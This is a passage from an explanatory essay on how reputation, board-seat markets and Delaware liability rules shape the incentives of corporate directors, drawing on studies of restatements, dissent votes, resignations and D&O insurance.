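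This differs from the findings of Srinivasan and of Fich and Shivdasani, possibly because other boards learned different things about the directors from each scandal. Many investigations concluded that the company had been careless in how it granted options, and some directors did not know, and perhaps could not have known, that the options they approved were backdated. Another company might reasonably decide that such a director was still a good judge of strategy or accounts. This suggests that reputation may do little to deter carelessness, because other companies may forgive a failure of oversight when the directors can plausibly say that they did not know.

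### Unequal penalties

Directors on the same board can have different prospects after a scandal. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's review, directors with strong professional networks are less likely to lose seats after a restatement, while those with earlier social or professional ties to the chief executive are more likely to lose them. Such ties may make others doubt that a director was independent, but a wide network helps her find another seat regardless of how well she did her job.

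Directors who are in short supply may also lose fewer seats after a fraud. In *Unintended Consequences*, Wernicke (2021) described research with Ivana Naumovska and Edward Zajac on 2,030 directors of large American companies whose accounting frauds became public between 1996 and 2012. They counted the seats each director won and lost on other boards over the next three years. The net loss was 21.65 percent smaller for women and ethnic minority directors than for white men.

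Wernicke and his co-authors attributed this to companies wanting more diverse boards and believing that suitable candidates were hard to find. Their evidence on retention fits that explanation. When a director from a company with a fraud was the only woman or minority member of another board, she had a 20 percent chance of leaving that board. The chance was 23 percent with one other such member and 48 percent with two others. The penalty was also smaller when the business press wrote more about diversity.

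Liu, Malik and Schoenfeld (2022), in *Falling through the Glass Ceiling*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about women. They used data on 6,887 American companies from 2001 to 2018 and compared men and women on the same board in the same year, so differences between companies cannot explain their results. In ordinary years, 8.7 percent of directors left, and women were 0.7 percentage points less likely to leave than comparable men. In the year after a restatement, women's departure rate rose by 1.1 points while men's did not change. The rise was larger when a man chaired the board. The women who left also later received fewer seats elsewhere than the men who left the same company. Ethnic minority directors did not become more likely to leave.

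The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because one measures net changes in seats on other boards after major frauds and the other mainly measures departures from the company's own board after restatements of every kind. A woman could be more likely to lose her seat at the company that restated and still keep her seats on other boards. But Liu and colleagues' finding about later seats is hard to reconcile with a general immunity for women. *Women Directors' Turnover Following Financial Misconduct* (Saeed and Riaz, 2023) found higher turnover among women at 103 Chinese companies accused of misconduct between 2011 and 2019, especially in male-dominated industries.

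An ordinary restatement may do little to most directors' careers. Liu and colleagues found no increase in departures among men, who held most of the seats, in the year after a restatement. Their sample included minor corrections, and restatements occurred in 7.5 percent of the company-years they studied. Srinivasan found the heaviest losses after severe downward restatements, so the large figures from 1997 to 2001 may apply mainly to serious cases. The studies also differ in scope, since Liu and colleagues covered all directors for one year after a restatement, whereas Srinivasan followed outside directors for three.

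### Penalties for bystanders

Some directors are penalized for failures they had little chance to prevent. About 19 percent of the directors in Srinivasan's main group had served for less time than the misstatement lasted, and many had joined near the end of that period or after it. Some of them may have helped to uncover the problem. But directors who had served through more of the misstatement were more likely to leave and lost more seats elsewhere.

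A fraud lawsuit can also harm the careers of directors at other companies. Suppose Ana sits on the audit committees of two companies, and shareholders sue the first for fraud. Ben serves with her on the second company's audit committee and has no connection with the first. Shakya (2023), in *Reputational Spillovers between Board Directors*, studied directors in Ben's position. Before the lawsuit, they were 16 percentage points more likely than other directors of their company to be chairing the audit committee three years later. After it, the gap was 12.7 points. Their chance of reappointment to the committee also fell by 2.5 points relative to other directors.

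Shakya found no such effect if Ana served only on a different committee at the second company, so a general link between the two companies is unlikely to explain the effect. The effect was stronger for directors with less of a reputation of their own. The affected directors did not lose their board seats as a result, and even the audit committee members of the sued companies mostly kept theirs, although they often lost their committee posts. Studies that count only board seats miss these demotions.

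Shakya suggests that the risk of sharing a colleague's disgrace could encourage directors to associate with good monitors and to speak up about bad ones. It could also lead them to avoid the boards that most need help. But the measured effects on bystanders are small, and directors may not foresee them.

### Other reasons for losing a seat

Some departures after a scandal may be voluntary, but companies rarely explain why a director has left. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) found that surprise departures often came before bad news. Street's review concluded that researchers disagree about how many departures are voluntary, partly because they infer the motive from public records instead of asking the directors.

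Withheld votes and share prices avoid this problem because directors do not choose them. Fich and Shivdasani found that directors connected with a fraud were more likely to lose seats at companies with stronger governance, and that the value of those companies rose when the directors left. Srinivasan found that a downward restatement lowered the share prices of other companies that shared a director with the restating company. The average drop relative to their industries was 0.24 percent, and it was 1.41 percent where the shared director was the other company's chief executive. These drops suggest that investors thought less of the directors involved, although the 0.24 percent drop is only weakly significant and could partly reflect business ties between the companies.

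Srinivasan argued that a director suffers whether she resigns or the company removes her, since she loses the benefits of the seat either way. But a director who resigns freely loses less, because she presumably thinks the seat has become more trouble than it is worth. Counting its full value as a penalty would overstate her loss, although she may still be worse off than if the scandal had never happened.

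Directors also lose board seats for reasons unrelated to scandal. They retire, their companies merge, and some boards and investors limit how many seats a person may hold. If a director gives up two of her five seats to comply with such a limit, simply comparing her seats before and after a lawsuit will make the lawsuit appear to be the cause. Comparing her with similar directors in the same years removes most of this problem. Srinivasan's matched directors lost 12 percent of their other seats without a restatement, so the Conference Board's figures probably include some losses unrelated to litigation. The period the Conference Board studied also includes the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors and changed what many boards were looking for.

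All of these studies leave out the failures that nobody discovered. About 270 companies faced inquiries over backdating, but Ertimur and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that far more had probably done it. Directors of the undiscovered companies kept their seats, so the average penalty for poor oversight must be smaller than the average penalty after discovery. Some of the worst discovered failures are missing too. Srinivasan had to drop 187 of the 794 restatements on his original list because the companies had merged or left the stock exchange and stopped publishing details of their directors. Everyone on those boards lost a seat at a listed company, and some may have lost others.

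A restatement may be a sign of good oversight, because someone found the error. Srinivasan's results suggest that the blame directors received for letting the error happen outweighed any credit for finding it, at least in severe cases. If so, the penalty gives an audit committee some reason to correct small errors before they become severe, but also a reason to keep quiet about a large one.

### The expected cost in dollars

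Comparing these penalties with other incentives requires a dollar value for a board seat. Yermack estimated that a seat is worth about $1 million to a new director, assuming 10 to 15 years of service at nearly $100,000 a year, including meeting fees and benefits. An ordinary bad year raises a director's chance of leaving by less than one percentage point, which at that value is an expected loss of less than $9,000. The 0.2 additional seats that followed two good years are worth about $200,000.

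The second figure looks large compared with what directors earned from equity. Over five years, the median director in Yermack's sample received $286,000 in retainers and gains on stock and options. The median was $145,000 at companies in the worst-performing tenth and $718,000 at those in the best. But the estimate of 0.2 seats is imprecise, and the gains became statistically detectable only over four years. A new seat also takes work. If a director spends 250 hours a year on it and could earn $300 an hour elsewhere, a fee of $100,000 leaves her only $25,000 a year better off, and the seat is worth closer to $250,000 than $1 million.

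Now suppose that a director suspects managers of overstating profits and decides to say nothing. In fees from lost seats, her silence can be expected to cost her

expected cost = chance of discovery × extra seats lost after discovery × value of a seat

Srinivasan's matched comparison can be used to estimate how many seats a director loses after a restatement. Directors of restating companies were 15 percentage points more likely than those of matched companies to lose their seat on that board, an average loss of 0.15 of a seat. On other boards, the outside directors of each restating company together lost 0.76 more seats than those of the matched company. With an average of 4.8 outside directors, that is 0.16 of a seat each, which brings the total loss per director to 0.31 of a seat. The chance of discovery is unknown and has to be assumed. If it is 30 percent and a seat is worth $1 million,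 the expected cost to a director is 0.3 × 0.31 × $1,000,000, or $93,000.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed chance of discovery | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extra seats lost after discovery | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Value of a seat | $250,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected cost | about $8,000 | $93,000 | $300,000 |

The high case compares downward restatements with technical ones, so it includes all losses from the company's poor performance. The middle case is probably too high for most of the directors Srinivasan studied. Half of the companies that restated downward had total assets below $224 million, and seats at companies of that size pay much less than those in Yermack's Fortune 500 sample. Directors at today's S&P 500 companies earn more than three times what Yermack assumed, so the same calculation would give proportionally larger figures for them. Delayed discovery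 lowers the figures. Most of the backdating happened in the late 1990s and came to light around 2006. If discovery takes ten years, discounting at 5 percent a year reduces $93,000 to about $57,000, and a director in her sixties may have retired by then.

After a serious misstatement comes to light, a typical director probably loses more money from lost board seats than from the fall in her stock. The median outside director in Srinivasan's main group owned $255,000 of the company's shares and would have lost about $65,000 on them over the year of the announcement. The expected loss of 0.31 seats is worth $310,000 at a million dollars a seat and $78,000 at the lower value. This can be consistent with Yermack's finding that pay dominates, because his finding is an average over good and bad years at large companies.

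The incentive for everyday care is much weaker than the incentive to act on a suspicion. Suppose that 50 extra hours of reading and questioning each year would lower the chance of a serious misstatement by one percentage point. In the middle case, where the director would lose $93,000, that work has an expected saving of $930, or less than $19 an hour. A director who thinks only about future fees would have little reason to do it.

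These sums apply only to directors who have paid seats to lose. An unpaid charity director who sits on no corporate boards would lose no income from board seats, and a trustee with a small fee would lose little. Srinivasan left seats at charities and private companies out of his counts because companies don't report them consistently. Unpaid directors and trustees with small fees may still have prestige and contacts at stake, but these studies did not measure those.

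## Whether concern for reputation changes how directors act

To learn whether the threat of losing board seats after a scandal changes how directors behave, researchers have studied how often directors come to meetings, whether they vote against management, and when they resign. The evidence suggests that directors act to protect their reputations. Some watch management more closely, but they also neglect their less prestigious boards and leave companies heading for trouble.

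### The same director on different boards

Masulis and Mobbs (2013), in *Independent director incentives*, compared how the same people behaved on different boards. Comparing directors who have good reputations with those who don't would reveal little about incentives, because the first group may simply be more able or conscientious. Masulis and Mobbs studied independent directors of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small American firms, from 1997 to 2006. About half sat on more than one of these companies' boards.

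Masulis and Mobbs ranked each director's seats by the market value of the company, because larger companies bring more visibility, higher fees and better chances of further seats. A seat ranked high if the company was worth at least 10 percent more than the smallest one the director served, and low if it was worth at least 10 percent less than the largest. A seat at a $5 billion company therefore ranks high for a director whose other company is worth $1 billion, but low for one whose other company is worth $50 billion. For the median director with several seats, the largest company was worth 3.7 times as much as the smallest.

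American companies must disclose when a director misses more than a quarter of board meetings. Directors missed that many in 3.08 percent of cases at their lowest-ranked company and 2.13 percent at their highest-ranked. After adjusting for the company's size and for differences between directors and boards, Masulis and Mobbs estimated that a director was about a third less likely to miss that many meetings at a high-ranked seat than at a low-ranked one. Vernon Loucks, for example, never missed more than a quarter of the meetings in a year at the brewer Anheuser-Busch, his largest company, but did so in two years at the much smaller Affymetrix.

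One version of the test compared only the boards on which the same director served. Her character, wealth, education and age are the same on every board, so they cannot explain why she attends one board's meetings more faithfully than another's. The pattern remained, but this version could not separate the effect of prestige from that of other advantages of large companies, such as higher fees.

Masulis and Mobbs looked for cases where a board seat rose in a director's ranking only because another of her companies had lost value. They found 319 and compared these directors with their colleagues on the same board. Over the next two years, the directors became less likely to miss meetings, relative to those colleagues. The effect was stronger in the 81 cases where the company that rose in the ranking had not grown. This is good evidence that relative prestige matters, although some of these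 directors may have had more time because they left the shrinking company during those two years.

Directors with higher fees also had better attendance, but the size of a director's shareholding made no measurable difference. Directors with only one board seat missed fewer meetings too. A trustee with no equity and no other post might therefore be as diligent as a director who owns shares, at least in attending meetings.

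Directors were also more willing to leave low-ranked seats. When a low-ranked company's stock performance fell from the top quarter of companies to the bottom quarter, the chance that a director would leave within a year rose from 10.5 to 13.1 percent. The chance did not change significantly for high-ranked seats. Ewelt-Knauer, Gerstel and colleagues found a similar pattern in *What motivates independent directors to join or leave boards?* (2024), which used a larger sample from 1999 to 2019. Directors tended to give up the seats that ranked lowest in reputation among those they held, and the ones that took the most time.

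Better attendance matters only if it leads to better oversight. Masulis and Mobbs found that companies were more profitable and more highly valued when more of their directors ranked the seat high among their board seats. One additional such director on a board of nine was associated with a 10 percent higher ratio of market value to book value. That is too large to be credible as the effect of one person's effort, and part of it probably arises because a company whose share price rises also moves up its directors' rankings. When they used only changes in ranking caused by other companies, value still rose by 8.9 percent relative to similar companies, but the gain in profitability was no longer significant once they added controls.

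The evidence on dismissals measures oversight more directly. When stock performance fell from the top quarter to the bottom quarter, the chance that the board would force out the chief executive rose by 97 percent if no director ranked the seat high, and by 126 percent if an average share of directors did.

*Reputation Incentives of Independent Directors*, a later study by the same researchers, examined specific failures. Each additional director who ranked the seat high was associated with a 1.43 percentage point lower chance that the company would breach its loan terms and a 0.57 point lower chance that it would backdate its chief executive's options. Lawsuits, dividend cuts and removal from a stock exchange were also less common. Careful directors may prefer well-run companies in the first place, but most of the results held when the researchers used rankings from one or two years earlier.

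These boards also approved more share buybacks and dividend increases, which please shareholders but don't help anyone else the company might harm. And if directors have a fixed amount of time and divide it mainly according to prestige, some of the gains at large companies are matched by losses at small ones. Directors' attention does seem to matter. In separate research, Ronald Masulis found that about 20 percent of independent directors are significantly distracted in a typical year, and that companies whose directors were more preoccupied declined in value and profitability.

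### How Chinese directors vote

Attendance does not show whether a director challenged anyone. American companies do not publish how individual directors vote, but in 2004 China's securities regulator began requiring listed companies to disclose these votes and directors' reasons for dissenting. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, collected every case from 2004 to 2012 in which an independent director voted against a proposal or abstained. They found 859 such proposals, many of them about investments, deals with related companies, or accounting.

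Chinese independent directors are a useful group for studying how directors with little equity behave. They earned about $6,840 a year on average, and a director who represented an outside holder of more than 1 percent of the shares could not count as independent. Ownership is therefore unlikely to explain much of what they did.

Dissent was rare in China. It occurred in about 0.6 percent of board meetings, and only 5.9 percent of independent directors dissented even once in the nine years. It was also rare in Israel, where researchers who read board minutes found that directors disagreed with the chief executive in about 2 percent of meetings.

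Jiang and colleagues compared independent directors who voted differently on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals cannot explain the results. On average, 34.1 percent of the independent directors dissented on these split votes.

| Difference from a colleague voting on the same proposal | Change in the chance of dissent |
|---|---|
| Ten years older | 2.8 points lower |
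| In her first term instead of her second | About 5 points lower |
| More press coverage (one standard deviation) | About 4 points higher |
| More board seats (one standard deviation) | 2.5 to 4.1 points higher |

The effect of age matches the prediction of Holmström's model, but the effect of a first term shows an opposing incentive. Chinese directors may serve at most two three-year terms, so only a director in her first term needs management's goodwill to be reappointed.

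Age mattered only among prominent directors. Among those mentioned in leading newspapers, being ten years older lowered the chance of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of 45.6 percent. Well-known directors in mid-career were thus by far the most likely to object. Lawyers dissented more than any other profession, while chairs and chief executives of other companies dissented least. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders, such as a shared home town or university, were also less likely to object.

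Directors who dissented were less likely than their colleagues to be reappointed at the same company (44.6 versus 55.6 percent) and more likely to leave before their term ended (10.7 versus 7.1 percent). But over the next three years they gained, on average, 0.15 more seats on other boards than colleagues who had voted with management. For a director in her first term, the 11-point lower chance of reappointment and the gain of 0.15 seats elsewhere roughly cancel out.

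The gain in seats from dissenting was significant only among directors with no press coverage or no other seats, who were less likely to dissent. Prominent directors dissented more often but did not measurably gain seats by doing so. They may have been protecting a reputation they already had, or their standing may have made it safer to say what they thought.

Dissent also protected directors from the regulator, which penalized 43.9 percent of independent directors when their company broke the rules. Jiang and colleagues estimated that dissenting reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31 percent. Some dissenters were therefore probably thinking more of sanctions than of future board seats, which would fit the behavior of the lawyers. Wenzhi Ding and co-authors found in *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* that Chinese directors voted against management more often after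 the regulator had punished someone in their network for negligence. The effect was long-lasting, and it was stronger if the two shared a profession or gender.

Objecting seldom stopped a proposal (92 percent of the disputed ones passed), but it did alert outsiders. In the week of a dissent, press coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level. The share price fell by 2.0 to 2.6 percent on average, and banks lent the company less afterward. The regulator almost always opened an investigation.

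Other evidence from China is less encouraging. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* reports that investors valued vigilant directors but that these directors tended to lose more seats, possibly because Chinese companies prefer lax ones. Levit and Malenko's model predicts this pattern where managers control appointments. The two studies measured vigilance differently, and Jiang and his colleagues compared directors only within boards where someone had objected. Neither result is strong evidence about the great majority of boards, where no one ever objects.

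### What companies rewarded in Pennsylvania

In 1990 Pennsylvania passed a law that made it extremely costly to take over a company against its board's wishes. Szewczyk and Tsetsekos (1992), in *State Intervention in the Market for Corporate Control*, described it as widely considered the most severe law of its generation. Such laws protect managers' jobs but deprive shareholders of the high prices that hostile buyers often offer. The law applied automatically unless a board opted out by July 26, 1990. Every board had to decide, at about the same time, whether to keep a protection that its managers would probably want and its shareholders would not.

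Coles and Hoi (2003), in *New Evidence on the Market for Directors*, followed these directors. Those whose boards rejected all of the law's protections were three times as likely to gain seats at other companies as those whose boards kept them all, and 30 percent more likely to keep their seats at the original company. Outside directors accounted for the difference in gaining other seats, and executives on the board accounted for the difference in keeping seats.

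Directors whose boards opted out of state antitakeover laws attracted more offers to join other boards. This is some of the clearest evidence that other companies reward directors for siding with shareholders, but the boards that opted out were different to begin with. *Who Opts out of State Antitakeover Protection?* (Wahal, Wiles and Zenner, 1995) found that insiders controlled fewer votes at these companies, which were also less likely to have takeover defenses of their own. Their directors might have attracted more offers whatever they did about the law. The whole board also made the decision, so a director who had argued for the losing side got the same credit or blame as everyone else.

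The evidence also doesn't show that directors opted out of the protections to win board seats, since few could have known in 1990 how other companies would respond. A director who kept the protections because she thought a takeover would hurt employees or the local town would have fared no better than one who kept them to shield the chief executive. So a director whose job is to protect the public cannot count on the market for corporate directors to reward her for doing it.

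### Leaving before the bad news

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) argue in *The dark side of outside directors* that outside directors tend to quit when companies need them most. Outside directors lose little by leaving, whereas an executive who resigns from the board usually has to give up her job as well, so she has good reason to stay and fix things when trouble is coming. The paper opens with the case of the carmaker Ford, whose board the chairmen of Vodafone and Nokia both left in October 2008, during the financial crisis. Ford said that they had heavy responsibilities elsewhere.

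A revised version, *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015), examines 7,154 departures of independent directors from American companies between 1999 and 2010. Most were easy to explain, usually by retirement. The paper counts a departure as a surprise if the director's age, other commitments and attendance, together with the company's condition, implied at least a 75 percent chance that she would stay another year. About 30 percent of departures were surprises.

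In the year after a director's surprise departure, a company was about a quarter more likely than average to restate its accounts because of irregularities, and similarly more likely to face a shareholder class action for fraud. Its stock also did worse. Nothing similar followed expected departures. The chance of at least one serious setback (such a restatement or lawsuit, a badly received acquisition, or an extreme fall in the share price) rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 18.8 percent. Roughly four in five companies had no such setback after a surprise departure, so one resignation is only a weak warning.

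It is more likely that directors left because they saw trouble coming than that the trouble arose because companies had lost their best monitors. Many of the false accounts dated from before the director left. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also studied 124 directors who died in office, since a death removes a monitor but cannot be a response to coming bad news. They found no increase in later trouble that they could attribute to these deaths, though with so few deaths they could have missed a modest effect.

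Some of them may have wanted to avoid extra work, because boards meet more often after the share price falls. Evidence on public criticism points more directly to reputation. Harvard Business Review's *Board Directors Are More Likely to Leave* (2017) describes a study of S&P 1500 boards from 2003 to 2014. The researchers adjusted for company performance and found that directors were 15 percent more likely to leave after influential analysts downgraded the company and 29 percent more likely after criticism in the media. In Fahlenbrach and colleagues' sample, 7.5 percent of independent directors left each year, and a 29 percent increase would raise that figure to 9.7 percent.

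Directors who were executives of other companies or held several board seats were especially likely to leave, while board chairs were less likely to. Directors of criticized companies also joined more new boards, whether or not they left the criticized company's board. The researchers had predicted this because they thought directors could protect their reputations by associating themselves with other companies.

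Quitting early offers directors only partial protection. Dou (2017), in *Leaving before bad times*, found that directors who left before a lawsuit or restatement lost more of their board seats than those who stayed through it, though fewer than those who left afterward. This suggests that other companies notice when a director leaves just before trouble, but it does not prove that staying is the better strategy, because the directors who stayed may have been less to blame.

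### What a resignation does for other people

When an experienced director leaves, the company loses someone who knew enough to be worried, and her successor may be less likely to object. According to a summary of research by Yang and co-authors, Chinese directors resigned more often after a new securities law raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts, and their replacements appeared to be weaker monitors.

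A resignation can still give investors some warning. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that share prices fell when companies announced surprise departures. But investors seldom learn why the director left. *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, by Eckstein and Granov, examined 3,825 resignations at S&P 500 companies between 2016 and 2024 and found that only four of the companies' announcements mentioned a disagreement. Even these often came after the conflict was public. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the company reported no disagreement, but later news reports described his objections to its focus on the metaverse.

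Concern for reputation helps to explain this silence. Eckstein and Granov argue that other companies may regard a director who resigns in protest as a troublemaker. She may also fear being sued, because two Delaware decisions in 2013 suggested that directors could be liable for resigning from a troubled company.

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, compared directors who announced their resignations publicly with those who left quietly. Those who went public were typically in their mid-fifties and still working, while the others were in their mid-sixties and retiring altogether. Directors with careers to protect may want to make clear that they were not responsible for what happened at the company after they left.

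An unexplained resignation helps shareholders most, because they can sell their stock. People who live near a dangerous plant or use an unsafe product cannot protect themselves unless they know what the director knew. A dissent under the Chinese rules is much more useful to them because it identifies the proposal and gives the director's reasons while she is still on the board.

Fahlenbrach and colleagues suggested designing directors' pay so that quitting ahead of bad news would cost them more. A company could do this by deferring part of the fee, even for directors who hold no stock. Deferral would not work for unpaid charity directors, and it might keep directors from resigning in protest even when they had good reason to.

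### What directors say about their motives

Directors often name reputation as a concern. In a 2012 web survey of 193 directors by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, it ranked first among non-financial risks. *Reputation Incentives of Independent Directors* notes that the directors linked it with liability, integrity, fraud and ethics. In a 2009 survey cited by Fahlenbrach and colleagues, 26 percent of directors who had resigned or planned to do so gave personal liability and reputation as reasons. A director interviewed for the Harvard Business Review article recalled being relieved not to have been on the board of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The director said nobody wants to become "untouchable" for future posts.

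What directors say about reputation is weak evidence of what they do. A director who says that reputation is a major risk may mean the company's reputation rather than her own. She also has reason to give a respectable answer. *The dark side of outside directors* cites Bar-Hava and Segal's study of 900 director departures, which sorted them by the reason the director gave. The risk of a lawsuit rose after departures of every kind, including those that supposedly had nothing to do with a disagreement. Bar-Hava and Segal concluded that not all directors tell the truth about why they leave.

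Even when directors answer honestly in a survey that they care about prestige, their answers don't show how that concern affects their behavior. Fama and Jensen thought that directors who valued their standing would monitor carefully. Myles Mace argued in 1971 that directors served for pay, prestige and experience, and therefore worked to keep their seats instead of watching the chief executive. The survey answers fit both accounts. The director who was glad to have missed Enron might have asked harder questions there, or might have resigned a year earlier.

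### When directors speak up, stay silent or leave

Concern for reputation is most likely to make a director challenge managers she suspects of hiding a serious problem when three conditions hold: outsiders will learn that she did, the people who fill board seats want directors who do this, and losing her current seat would do her little harm. A prominent Chinese director in her second term often meets the first and third conditions. An American director's vote is private, so challenging the chief executive may harm her as much as it would a Chinese director while bringing her little credit elsewhere.

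A director who knows of a problem at the company is more likely to stay silent if management decides whether she is renominated and the problem may never come to light. Once the problem seems likely to surface, leaving becomes more attractive, particularly if she holds several seats and this is a minor one. If it is her most prestigious seat, she has more to lose by leaving and more reason to help fix the problem.

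None of these studies covers charities or trusts, but the same reasoning suggests that how much a post matters to its holder could be as important as whether it comes with stock. A trustee whom the public associates with one institution would find it harder to escape the association with its failures than a famous executive who joined a small charity's board as a favor and can leave with little loss.

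Institutions can make speaking up more rewarding by publishing dissents, or by requiring directors who resign to explain why. But if it takes many years to learn who was right, publishing votes may encourage the conformity Prat described.

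## How law and insurance shield directors from paying

American shareholders often sue boards, but a lawsuit must overcome several legal protections before an outside director owes anything, and an insurer usually pays whatever the director does owe. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, concluded that the main threats to outside directors who do their job badly are lost time, aggravation and harm to reputation. If so, the fear of being sued is largely a concern for reputation.

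A hypothetical claim shows how the protections work together. A medical pump maker with ten outside directors sells a faulty model for three years. Recalls, fines and compensation to patients cost the company $200 million. Of this, $80 million comes from pumps sold before the board received a written warning, and $120 million from pumps sold afterward. A shareholder sues the ten directors for the full amount. The company is incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties.

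### Getting a claim to court

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which means informing themselves and deliberating properly, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting the company's interests before their own. When a shareholder challenges a decision, Delaware judges apply the business judgment rule, presuming that the directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly thought the decision was good for the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts this presumption, for example by showing gross negligence or a conflict of interest, the judge will not ask whether the decision was wise.

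The rule protects decisions, and the pump company's directors never considered the safety of the pumps, so the claim remains at $200 million. If the board had compared two designs and picked the cheaper one, the case would probably end here.

The next obstacle is that the claim belongs to the company, because the company suffered the loss. The board normally decides whether to pursue it, and directors rarely sue themselves. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but she must first ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. In Delaware, asking is generally considered futile if at least half of the current directors face a substantial likelihood of liability or are not independent of someone who does.

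She has to show this with specific facts before she can question anyone under oath. Her main source is the company's own records, since Delaware lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect certain board minutes and papers. *Lessons for directors as personal liability evolves in Delaware courts* (Boessenecker and Phadke, 2024) explains that plaintiffs search these for signs that the board was inactive on the problem that later hurt the company. A thorough record can persuade them not to sue. Delaware narrowed access to some records in 2025, and its Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026, according to *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework* (Montgomery, 2026).

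Many suits fail at this stage. The hypothetical suit survives because the minutes show that every director received the warning and that the board never discussed it.

### Van Gorkom and exculpation

Exculpation exists largely because of *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a case about the sale of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union. In 1980 its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, negotiated a price of $55 a share, well above the market price. The directors heard a 20-minute presentation and approved the sale after about two hours, without reading the merger agreement or asking for a valuation study. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, although their honesty was not in question, and held them personally liable for any amount by which the fair value of the shares exceeded $55.

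Insurance for directors was already becoming expensive and hard to get. *Cooking Caremark?* describes fears after the ruling that Delaware companies would struggle to find directors. In 1986 the state's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7), which is now part of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. It lets a company's charter remove directors' personal liability for damages to the company or its shareholders for breaches of duty, with exceptions for

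- breaches of the duty of loyalty
- acts or omissions not in good faith, intentional misconduct and knowing violations of law
- unlawful dividends and share repurchases
- transactions that gave the director an improper personal benefit.

A charter provision can excuse mainly carelessness, including gross negligence like that in *Van Gorkom*. Nearly all large Delaware companies have such a provision. It removes only damages, so a court can still block a careless sale before it happens. Since 2022, charters have also been able to protect senior executives, but not in derivative suits, so outside directors are better protected in those suits.

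Before the warning arrived, the pump company's directors were at most grossly negligent, so exculpation removes $80 million of the claim. The other $120 million remains because the shareholder alleges that the directors knew of the danger after the warning and chose to ignore it, which would be bad faith.

### Indemnification and insurance

Delaware lets a company reimburse a director for legal costs, damages and settlements if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving the company's interests, or at least not opposing them. Black and colleagues found that almost all public companies had promised to pay as much as the law allows, including legal fees as they arise.

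Derivative suits are different because the damages go to the company. If the company reimbursed the directors, it would be paying itself. Delaware law therefore lets it cover their legal expenses in such a suit, but not the damages or a settlement. The pump company pays its directors' $10 million in legal fees but cannot cover the $120 million claim against them.

Directors' and officers' insurance can cover losses that the company may not. A typical policy has three parts. The first pays directors and executives directly when the company cannot or will not, the second reimburses the company when it pays for them, and the third covers the company's own liability in securities suits. In a 2004 survey that Black and colleagues cite, every responding public company had such insurance, and 98 percent of companies had no deductible for individuals.

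These policies exclude deliberate fraud, crimes and illegal personal profits. A director who consciously neglects her duties has not necessarily done any of these things, so insurance may still cover her when exculpation and indemnification do not. Many policies apply the fraud exclusion only after a final court judgment, so a director who settles keeps her coverage.

Suppose the pump company's policy pays up to $100 million. If the shareholder won the full $120 million at trial, the directors would owe the remaining $20 million, or $2 million each if they split it equally.

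### Why both sides prefer to settle

The directors will probably not have to pay even this. If the shareholder has a 20 percent chance of winning $120 million, the expected award is $24 million. The insurer would expect to pay $20 million of that, and the directors $4 million, or $400,000 each. The shareholder's side would expect to net $19 million if a trial cost it another $5 million.

A $20 million settlement paid entirely by the insurer is better for the shareholder's side than a trial. The insurer pays no more than it would expect to pay in damages, and the directors pay nothing. In many states, an insurer that unreasonably rejects a settlement within the policy limit also risks having to pay the whole judgment.

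The lawyers who run these cases usually take their fee from the recovery, so they have a strong reason to accept insurance money. To collect more than the policy limit, they would have to win at trial and then pursue the directors' savings and houses. Proving deliberate fraud could also reduce the recovery, because the insurer might then not have to pay at all.

| Protection | Effect on the invented claim | Amount still at stake |
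|---|---|---|
| Business judgment rule | None, because the board made no decision | $200 million |
| Derivative suit rules | None, because the minutes support the claim | $200 million |
| Exculpation | Removes losses from carelessness | $120 million |
| Indemnification | Pays legal fees but not damages | $120 million |
| Insurance | Pays up to $100 million | $20 million |
| Settlement for $20 million | The insurer pays all of it | $0 |

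The directors pay nothing even though the example favors the shareholder at each early stage. The amount they can expect to pay hardly depends on how careless they were, so the prospect of damages gives them little reason to take more care.

### Bankruptcy and securities claims

The protections are much weaker when the company cannot pay its debts. Black and colleagues thought outside directors would almost never pay for an oversight failure themselves unless the company was insolvent.

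If the pump company goes bankrupt before the case ends, someone acting for its creditors can bring the claim without first persuading a judge that the board would refuse to sue. After the drug maker Teligent failed, the administrator of its bankruptcy plan brought a rare direct suit of this kind, described in *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025). According to Sidley (2026), the judge dismissed claims that the directors had ignored warnings, but allowed a claim that they had failed to set up an adequate reporting system.

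A bankrupt company also stops paying legal fees. The pump company's $100 million policy must cover the directors' $10 million in fees, and the executives' defense might use another $40 million. That leaves $50 million against a claim of $120 million, a gap of $7 million per director. The plaintiffs can now plausibly demand some of the directors' own money.

Without insurance, the directors could lose money even if they won, a situation Black and colleagues call "can't afford to win". A successful defense that costs $10 million would cost each of the ten directors $1 million, so each would be better off paying $300,000 to settle a claim with no merit.

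Federal securities law creates another gap in directors' protection, because an exculpation clause covers breaches of state-law duties to the company and its shareholders, not misleading statements to investors. Section 11 of the Securities Act makes directors liable for negligence when a company sells securities using a registration statement with a serious error or omission. To avoid liability, an outside director must prove that she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. For the parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as audited accounts, she need only prove that she had no reasonable ground for doubt.

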